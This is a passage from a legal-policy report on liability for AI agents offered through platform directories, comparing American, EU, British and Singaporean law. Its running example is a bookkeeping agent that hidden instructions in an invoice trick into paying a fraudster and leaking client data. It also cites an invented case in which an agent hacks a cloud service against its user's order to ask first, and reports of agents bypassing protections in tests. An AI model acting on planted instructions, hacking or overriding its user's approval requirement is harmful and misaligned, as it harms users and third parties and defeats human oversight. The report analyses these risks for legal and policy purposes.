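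For the bookkeeping agent, the closest counterpart to Google is the model provider. A provider that sold the vendor ordinary access to a general model would have a good defence, but that defence would be weaker if its engineers had helped the vendor design the payment agent. A host might be in the same position if it supplied the model and helped fit it to the vendor's software, though just listing the product would not make the host a component supplier.

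### Section 230 and the app stores

Federal law may protect a host even if state law would make it liable. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a website from most lawsuits over what its users post. To decide whether the law applies, courts ask whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim depends on treating it as a publisher, and whether another party supplied the content.

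App stores have used Section 230 as a defence with some success. In *Diep v. Apple*, people who had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from the App Store sued Apple after losing their money. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 barred claims based on Apple's decision to approve and offer the app. Section 230 did not bar claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe, but those failed because the plaintiffs had not described the alleged deception in enough detail.

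App stores have had less success defending claims over payments. Players of casino-style games sued Apple, Google and Meta, alleging that the companies profited from illegal gambling by processing purchases of virtual chips. In September 2025, Judge Edward Davila of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss most of the claims. He considered processing a payment separate from publishing an app. The California court in *Bolger* likewise rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim concerned Amazon's part in supplying a battery, not the listing's wording.

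If the bookkeeping firm complains that the host should never have listed the agent, its claim looks much like *Diep*. A complaint that the host's software released $40,000 without asking for confirmation has a better chance. Section 230 would be a still weaker defense if the host's own model decided to make the payment, because the criminal supplied only the hidden paragraph. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that plaintiffs and state officials already describe chatbot harms as design defects partly to avoid Section 230, as Florida's attorney general has done in a suit against OpenAI.

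Few of these rulings finally settle anything.

| Case | Kind of ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Bolger v. Amazon* | Appeals court reversed a win for Amazon before trial | California's Supreme Court declined review; the rule stands, but the ruling did not decide whether the battery was defective |
| *Amazon v. McMillan* | State supreme court answered a question from a federal court | Final on the meaning of "seller" in Texas |
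| *Diep v. Apple* | Appeals court upheld dismissal | Decided, but the opinion does not bind later courts |
| Casino app cases | Judge refused to dismiss most claims | Early ruling; the judge permitted an immediate appeal |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Judge refused to dismiss most claims | Settlement agreed in January 2026, with no trial |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Judge refused to dismiss; preliminary approval of a collective claim | No finding on discrimination; hearing in March 2027 |

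### Consumer protection and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A host that advertised a human review it never carried out would risk a deception case, even if a court would not hold it responsible for the vendor's agent.

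The FTC has already held app stores to account for payments in other companies' apps. It accused Apple, Google and Amazon of charging parents for purchases that children made without permission, often in outside developers' games. Apple agreed in 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million, and Google settled the same year. Amazon fought the case, and in 2016 a federal judge found it liable for billing customers without their informed consent. This is probably the most useful federal precedent on confirmation prompts. An agent host that processes payments without clear consent would be in a similar position, though a business customer that had knowingly switched on automatic payments would be less sympathetic than those parents.

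At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson applied existing law to agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because companies could use such language to escape liability for results they had caused. Ferguson said that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

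That principle rules out blaming the software, but it doesn't settle which of the companies behind it is liable. In the bookkeeping case, an employee of the victim told the tool to act. Ferguson has also been reluctant to punish the makers of general-purpose tools for what customers do with them. He dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership.

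Ferguson also said at an event that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers from this that companies will in practice need detailed logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. The remark is not a rule, but it indicates what investigators may request. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluator METR, reportedly covering controls on agents, customers' data and agents that acted outside their test environments. The investigation is not a finding that any of them broke the law.

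The firm cannot sue for its losses under the FTC Act, because the Act does not allow private lawsuits. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also made it harder for the FTC to win refunds. State consumer laws do allow private lawsuits, but many cover only purchases for personal or household use. A few, including those of Texas and Massachusetts, let businesses sue in some circumstances. Under those laws, the firm could argue that the host's or vendor's marketing misled it, even if it couldn't show that the agent was legally defective.

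### The position in Washington

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, summarising Bloomberg reporting). But the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on advanced AI, has also told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

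Lawsuits can encourage care only if someone is liable. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned in the same report that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable under current law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues that Congress or the courts would need to make three changes before AI companies would be liable for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps, especially for model developers.

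Liability is hard to assign under hacking law. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. It is also the basis of Amazon's case against Perplexity over its shopping agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly equipped for autonomous agents. If an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative, its developer may not have intended any intrusion.

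Negligence doesn't require intent, but someone must have failed to take reasonable precautions. If an agent does something that no careful developer would have anticipated, the victim may have no claim against anyone. The bookkeeping fraud is different because a criminal intended it and the method was familiar. Its victims' difficulties are the limits on recovering purely financial losses and the number of companies that can blame one another.

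Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gaps. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, even ones that had taken reasonable care, according to two October reports, by Stanciuc and by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The older AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, it would also make unenforceable any contract term between a developer and a deployer that unreasonably limits liability for harm caused by an AI system. If that became law, a host that developed the model itself might be unable to rely on a liability cap of 12 months' fees.

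The SAFE AI Act is the newest of these proposals. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise civil penalties and describe the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

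The client is clearly a third party and might have a claim under that clause. The firm might not count as a third party, because it installed the agent. The clause is also aimed at the model's developer, which in the example is neither the host nor the vendor. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

| Proposal | Main target | Basis of liability | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
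| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Defective design, missing warnings, broken express warranties; strict liability for dangerous defects | Introduced in the Senate |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm; also changes Section 230 | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills | Announced in the Senate |
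| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

All five proposals focus on companies that develop or use AI. A host that only lists and connects another company's agent fits neither description well. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm commentary, is the source for the details of the AI LEAD Act's strict liability, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) is the source for the details of the Trump America AI Act.

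### What no court has decided about hosts

No American court appears to have ruled on whether the operator of an agent directory must compensate someone harmed by an outside vendor's agent. A California judge would have to decide whether *Bolger*, which involved a battery, also applies to software that the host never owned, and whether it matters that the agent ran on the host's computers. A Texas judge would have to decide who the seller is when nobody sells anything outright.

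Courts have also not settled whether a host that reviews an agent has a duty to do so carefully. *Hanberry* suggests that a company can be liable for a careless endorsement, but that case involved a seal of approval on shoes, a finished product. A host approves software that can change the next day, so a court might hold it responsible only for what a competent reviewer could have found at the time. The case against the host would be stronger if it later received complaints and left the agent in place, though Section 230 could still bar a claim that amounts to blaming the host for not removing someone else's product.

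No court has settled how Section 230 applies to an AI agent's actions. *Diep* concerned an app that the victims chose from a store. An agent host, by contrast, may recommend the connector, run the model that selects the tool and send the payment request. A judge could treat those steps as one act of publishing or as several acts of the host's own. The combined lawsuits against Salesforce may produce an early ruling on what a host owes to strangers whose data its customers stored, though many of the data thefts in those cases involved no AI agent.

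## Who is liable under European, British and Singaporean rules?

The European Union has more legislation specifically for platforms and AI than the United States, but the property firm would probably still struggle to recover its $40,000 there. Its client would do better, because European data protection law gives individuals a right to compensation. Britain and Singapore rely mostly on general contract and negligence law, as American states do.

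### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The bookkeeping vendor is therefore the provider of its agent, and the property firm is the deployer. The company that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, including giving technical information to businesses that build on the model.

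The Act has no separate role for a company that runs a directory. If the host's own model reads the invoice and calls a vendor's payment tool, the host is already the provider of the AI system that made the mistake. If the vendor's agent runs elsewhere, the host may be only a distributor, a company that makes someone else's system available.

Under Article 25, anyone, including a distributor or deployer, who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying invoices. If the property firm told its bookkeeping agent to decide which prospective tenants were creditworthy, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have duties, such as risk management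 and technical documentation, that a firm of twelve people would find hard to meet.

Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

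Even then, the Act will do little to help the firm recover its money, because it relies on regulators and fines. In LG München I (2026), a case about Google's AI summaries, a Munich court noted that the Act itself only lets an injured party complain to the regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether customers download it or use it online. It exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A manufacturer is strictly liable if its product lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect. No contract can cap that liability towards the victim, and a criminal's part in the harm does not reduce it.

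A host that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. A host may also be liable for a vendor's defective tool that works as a component of the host's own assistant, if the host authorised or consented to the connection. According to the directive's introductory notes, a company does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. That probably protects a host that lets customers connect any MCP server they like. But if a host reviews and approves a particular tool, a court might treat that as consent.

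A host that only runs a marketplace is less likely to be liable. Suppose an agent injures a consumer, and its vendor has no importer or representative in the EU. The consumer can ask the host to name either a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied the agent. If the host doesn't do so within a month, it can be liable itself, but only if its marketplace lets consumers buy from traders and would lead an average consumer to think the agent came from the host or someone it controls. A host that keeps good records of its vendors can therefore usually avoid this liability.

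Neither loss in the bookkeeping example is likely to qualify. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, which could include family photographs deleted by an agent. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes. The firm is not an individual, and its $40,000 loss is purely financial. The client is an individual, but nobody destroyed or corrupted the passport scan, and the directive's introductory notes exclude claims based only on a breach of privacy. The client might still have a claim for a medically recognised psychological injury.

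Member states must also write the directive into national law by the same day, 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. An agent on sale before that date stays under the older rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives European platforms some of the protection that Section 230 gives American ones, but with more conditions. A company that stores information for others is not liable for illegal content or activity it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. A host would lose this exemption if it left a skill in its directory after customers sent several detailed reports that the skill was stealing passwords.

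Under Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts do not lose their exemption from liability just because they review what they list, as long as their checks are voluntary, diligent and in good faith. This weakens one excuse for promising customers so little. However, if a reviewer finds something illegal, the host then knows about it and must act.

The exemption does not apply to claims under consumer law if a marketplace presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform, or someone under its control, supplies it. A host that offered the bookkeeping agent as a "Pay my bills" button, with the vendor's name in small print, would risk losing the exemption for such claims. The property firm could not use this exception because it is a business.

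Like Section 230, the exemption fits a directory listing or skill file that the host stores for a vendor much better than it fits a payment that the host's own model initiates.

The DSA also requires marketplaces that serve consumers to trace their traders, with an exemption for small companies. Before a trader can sell, the marketplace must obtain its name, address, contact details, payment account details, any trade registration and a copy of an identity document or an electronic equivalent. It must also make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable. The MCP Registry only requires vendors to prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain, which would not meet these requirements.

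If such a marketplace learns that a trader has sold an illegal product or service, it must tell the consumers who bought it in the previous six months, provided it has their contact details. The hosts' contracts contain no similar promise to warn customers. But the legal duty might never arise in the bookkeeping case, because an honest vendor's badly designed agent may not be illegal.

### Who could claim in the bookkeeping case?

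The client's best claim is under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles individuals to compensation if a breach of its rules causes them financial loss or distress. The firm decided how to use the client's documents, so it must show that its security was appropriate. That would be difficult, because the agent needed only invoices and the firm also gave it access to passports.

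The vendor may also be liable if it handled the file for the firm and neglected its own security duties. The host may be liable too if its model processed the file. As in American states with full joint liability, any company that shares responsibility may have to pay the client in full and then pursue the others for their shares.

The DSA exemption probably would not protect the host from this claim. In *Russmedia* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not rely on an earlier version of the exemption to avoid its data protection duties. That case concerned advertisements on the marketplace's own site, so it does not settle whether a host is responsible for a file that a vendor's agent sends elsewhere.

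Compensation can be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of data taken from Facebook but had shown no further harm. A client whose passport and bank details went to a criminal could presumably expect more.

The firm has no such right, because the GDPR protects only natural persons, as LG München I confirmed when two publishing companies sued. It would have to rely on its contracts and national law. German negligence law generally does not cover purely financial losses, so the firm would face a similar obstacle to the one in the United States. However, German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and they often refuse to enforce a cap that undermines a contract's main duties. If German law governed the host's contract, a cap of 12 months' fees might be unenforceable.

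The firm's bank might protect it better than any of these laws. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of any mismatch before sending a euro transfer. The name on the criminal's account probably would not have matched the contractor's. But the warning helps only if a person sees it or the agent's software stops the payment.

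### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed another law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

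The proposal might have helped the property firm because it covered businesses as well as individuals and applied to any kind of loss that national law already compensated. But it would not have created a right to recover purely financial losses in countries that don't already have one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

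The debate reopened in 2026 after AI agents reportedly reached the systems of outside organisations during testing. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, had pointed to gaps in the law the incidents exposed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

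Virkkunen may be right about prevention, particularly since the Commission gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, but fines don't compensate victims. The new Product Liability Directive may not help with these incidents either, because it covers only products on the market or in service, and a company may cause harm while still testing its model.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

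In the Munich case, two related publishing companies sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then described the shop as known for dubious practices, explained how the supposed scam worked and included advice on what to do. It also linked the publishers to businesses they had no connection with. The first source it cited was an article that did not mention them.

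On 28 May 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had previously treated a search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it finds, so it had to act only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. For the same reasons, Google could not use the DSA's hosting exemption.

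Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could check it, much as a newspaper can be liable for a headline that the article inside corrects. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court also worried that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had not made the false claims.

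Google had also handled the publishers' complaints badly. Their lawyers emailed on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then used Google's online form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint, but did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice.

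The Munich ruling is a lower court's interim order that awards no damages, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Four days after the ruling, a Berlin court decided in Google's favour in a trademark case over AI Overviews that had named cheaper alternatives to a company's perfumes. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that every statement in those overviews had a link to a matching search result, and that users would not think Google itself was selling perfume. The firm considers the decisions compatible.

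Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the same principle in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and argues that it extends to any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. An agent host would fit that description when its own model rewords a vendor's answer. Suppose the property firm asks the host's assistant about a new contractor. A vendor's background-check tool returns records for two companies with similar names, and the host's model merges them and reports that the contractor has a fraud conviction. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the host made that statement, and the contractor could sue the host.

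A host could reduce this risk by showing the vendor's answer unchanged, under the vendor's name, which would be closer to the Berlin case. It could also compare its model's wording with the vendor's reply, much as the Munich court thought Google could compare its summaries with the linked pages. This comparison would not reveal errors in the vendor's reply itself.

The Munich court's reasoning suggests that the host is responsible for the evening summary that listed the fraud as a settled bill, if the host's own model wrote it. But the publishers in that case won because Google had damaged their reputation. The property firm is complaining about a financial loss, so it needs a different legal ground to recover its $40,000.

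The Hamm appeal court considered the liability of a business that uses an AI system. Aesthetify, a German provider of beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that gave false information about the company's doctors. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling to the Canadian airline decision. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling in June as not final and open to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

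Like Ayres and Balkin, Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that whoever deploys an AI agent should be responsible for what it does, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software.

### British regulators and existing law

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four British regulators responsible for competition and consumer protection, financial services, personal data, and communications. On 30 October 2026, they published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement also covers the regulators' current work and how they will cooperate as more people use these agents. In a letter on 16 November, DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

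A joint statement makes it harder for a company to argue that nobody has yet decided whether ordinary rules apply to agents, but it does not change the law or give a victim a new claim. The property firm's agent does business bookkeeping, so guidance about personal agents may be only partly relevant to it.

The Information Commission, the data regulator, had already said on 8 October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). It had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about agents that bypassed protections during tests, but had not found anyone in breach. It also asked for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code on agents.

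For now, the bookkeeping firm would depend on older laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not apply in Great Britain, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that people use online. The client could seek compensation under British data protection law, which still resembles the GDPR. If English law governs the firm's contract with the host, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 may let a court reject an unreasonable liability cap in the host's standard terms.

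British banks must also refund many victims whom criminals trick into sending money. The refund scheme covers businesses only if they have fewer than ten employees and a small turnover, so a firm of twelve does not qualify. Even for a smaller firm, it is unclear whether the scheme covers a fraud in which the criminal deceived the software and no person approved the payment.

### Singapore's paper on responsibility for agents

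*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals most directly with how to divide responsibility. It summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry. The paper covers private claims for compensation but not data protection, criminal law or insurance, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

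Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI. The group compared a misbehaving agent to a dangerous substance escaping from someone's land, for which the landowner can be liable even if they were not careless. Some members objected to classing agents as dangerous things.

Negligence normally requires foreseeable harm, but an agent can do something nobody expected. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and the exact way it happened matters much less. The bookkeeping vendor therefore could not escape liability just because it had never imagined white text on an invoice, because a payment agent sending money to the wrong person is an obvious risk.

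It is less clear whose knowledge counts when software makes a decision. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led two trading programs to swap currencies at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades because, it argued, the other side had known the price was a mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. The majority's test suits programs that follow fixed rules, but an AI agent may make choices its programmer never considered.

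The group tested its ideas on an invented case. A user, Alice, asks a personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it, and other customers' data leaks. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything important, but its written reasoning shows that it decided not to wait because she was asleep.

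The group considered what each party controlled and which precautions would have been reasonable. The table applies its approach to the bookkeeping case.

| IMDA's category | In the bookkeeping case | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that supplies the model | Train it to follow the user's instructions; disclose known weaknesses |
| Tooling provider | The company that runs the payment tool | Keep the tool secure; perhaps block plainly harmful actions |
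| System provider | The vendor | Test the agent; build in human approval; disclose remaining risks |
| Deployer or end user | The firm and its employee | Set limits; check important actions |
| Third party | The client | None, beyond choosing whom to trust with documents |

A host that only lists other companies' agents fits none of these categories. The paper includes "platform providers", but they supply platforms for building agents. If the host's own assistant used the vendor's tool, the host would be a system provider and would have to take the precautions that go with that role.

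Even with such a list, Alice's victims might not win a negligence claim. A court might find that the agent's maker had too distant a relationship with them to owe a duty of care. They would also have to prove which company's failure caused the hacking. They might use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, but it may not accurately show how the model reached its decision. The property firm's client would have similar trouble suing the vendor.

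The group therefore also considered strict liability. One company could compensate the victim first, then recover contributions from the others, which would spare the victim a long technical dispute. Some members feared that companies would face unlimited claims and careful developers would be no better off than careless ones. Others replied that even careful companies choose to release agents they know are unpredictable. Possible compromises included capping liability, covering only high-risk uses or consumer sales, and making the company disprove certain facts.

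The paper leaves three questions for further study, including how to divide duties between model developers, who shape an agent's basic behaviour, and companies further along the chain, who know more about its use. Another is how to help people with little bargaining power, who can be left with nearly all the risk if each company disclaims responsibility. For them, it suggests simpler dispute procedures or legal presumptions in the victim's favour. Singapore already limits some disclaimers by statute, but the group did not agree on where disclaimers should stop.

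The remaining question is who should pay when everyone took proper care and the agent still did something unforeseeable. Some members thought companies should accept this risk because they already know agents behave unexpectedly. Others doubted that knowing agents are unpredictable in general is enough to make a particular kind of harm foreseeable.

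## Can a platform refuse outside agents on safety grounds?

A host that might have to pay for an outside agent's mistakes will want the power to keep that agent out, but it can use the same power to shut out competitors. Suppose the property firm's host launches its own bookkeeping agent and a month later removes the vendor's, citing the danger of hidden instructions in invoices. The danger is real, but the host also gains the vendor's customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's directory terms would allow the removal, since both companies can delist a product at any time for any reason. American law has mostly left such decisions to the platform, while the European Union increasingly makes the largest platforms justify them.

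### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow this. Much of the dispute was about identification. A browser normally sends each website a line of text describing itself, and Perplexity chose not to use one that revealed the Assistant. Amazon could have used such a line to block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and its California counterpart.

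On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and the customers' permission was not enough. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order during the appeal.

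On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the person who entered was the user. The court found only that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers, and did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a platform's refusal. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

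The court also called Amazon's safety evidence weak. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue its claims in the lower court.

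### What the ruling implies for agents inside a host

The Assistant accessed Amazon from outside, without Amazon's agreement. A host that lists an agent in its directory has already let it in, and usually doesn't need hacking law to remove the agent because it can end the listing and cut the connection.

Hacking law could still matter when the agent runs on the vendor's own server. If the bookkeeping vendor's server uses an access token to open files that the firm keeps with the host, it communicates directly with the host's computer. That looks more like Power Ventures than Comet. If the host withdrew its permission and the vendor found another way in, the host would probably have a stronger claim than Amazon had. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough that the company itself would be accessing the computer.

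The same law is little help against an agent that misuses its legitimate access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by having a bad reason for entering permitted ones. The bookkeeping agent had permission to open the client's file, so sending the file to a criminal would be hard to treat as hacking.

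The court's description of the user as the one who acts does not establish that the property firm is responsible for the $40,000, though a host might also quote it to argue so. Smith wrote that the court was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including negligence and similar claims.

### eBay's ban on buying agents

The ruling left Amazon free to set rules for its customers through its terms of service. eBay set such rules in 2026, when it changed its user agreement to ban outside "buy for me" agents and AI chatbots that don't have its permission, according to E-Commerce Times' *AI Buying Agents Raise New Accountability Questions*.

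Blaine Nielsen, an executive at the commerce software company Rithum, told the publication that the ban gives eBay time to build approved ways for agents to connect, and to charge for them. Nielsen also said that a shopper could demand a refund by claiming that the agent made the purchase, and that an agent might bid far more than its user thinks an item is worth, forcing other bidders to pay more too. These concerns are reasonable, but they support spending limits and confirmation screens at least as well as they support a ban.

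eBay may also have trouble enforcing its rule. Agents can imitate human browsing, and aggressive filters may block people who use screen readers or voice control. The user agreement binds eBay's customers, but not necessarily the company that makes their agent. eBay might therefore have to close the accounts of people who were trying to buy something.

In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, the lawyers Melcher, Culp and Harned advise vendors to make their agents identify themselves, show the platform's terms to the human user and record what the user accepted. They note that platforms may hesitate to admit agents while liability for them is unclear. Following this advice would make an agent safer to admit, but a platform can also block an agent more easily when it identifies itself. Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify the Assistant, because Amazon had already refused to allow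 it.

### The WhatsApp order

EU competition law limits how far a dominant company can exclude others from its platform. Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses so that other AI companies could no longer offer their assistants there, leaving users with Meta's own. After the European Commission began to investigate, Meta offered to let those companies back for a fee.

On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continues. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy, said that competitors could not afford the fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and objected that some of the world's largest companies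 would get a paid product for free. ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp, according to Notebookcheck.

Meta had also argued that the outside assistants put technical pressure on its systems, but the Commission rejected this as a reason for excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Under EU competition law, a dominant company can defend an exclusion by providing evidence that it was objectively necessary. Strain on a messaging system is a different problem from an agent that might steal data, so the order doesn't show how the Commission would treat a well-documented security threat.

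### Android and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further and sets duties in advance for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Under Article 6(7), Google must give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted a binding decision that applies this duty to AI assistants.

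The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. One of them, screen automation, lets an assistant open other apps in a hidden window and operate them as a person would. It could order the week's groceries, for example, while the user does something else. Google had reserved this ability for its own services, such as the Gemini assistant. Google must open most of the features by 1 August 2027, and users will decide which assistants may use them.

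Article 6(7) also contains the host's main defence. Google may take measures to protect the operating system's integrity if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and Google has "duly justified" them. For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, the decision lets Google admit only assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. These standards must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

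Google must publish draft standards by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Each applicant should get a decision within four weeks. Google and independent bodies will both certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears appeals, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026).

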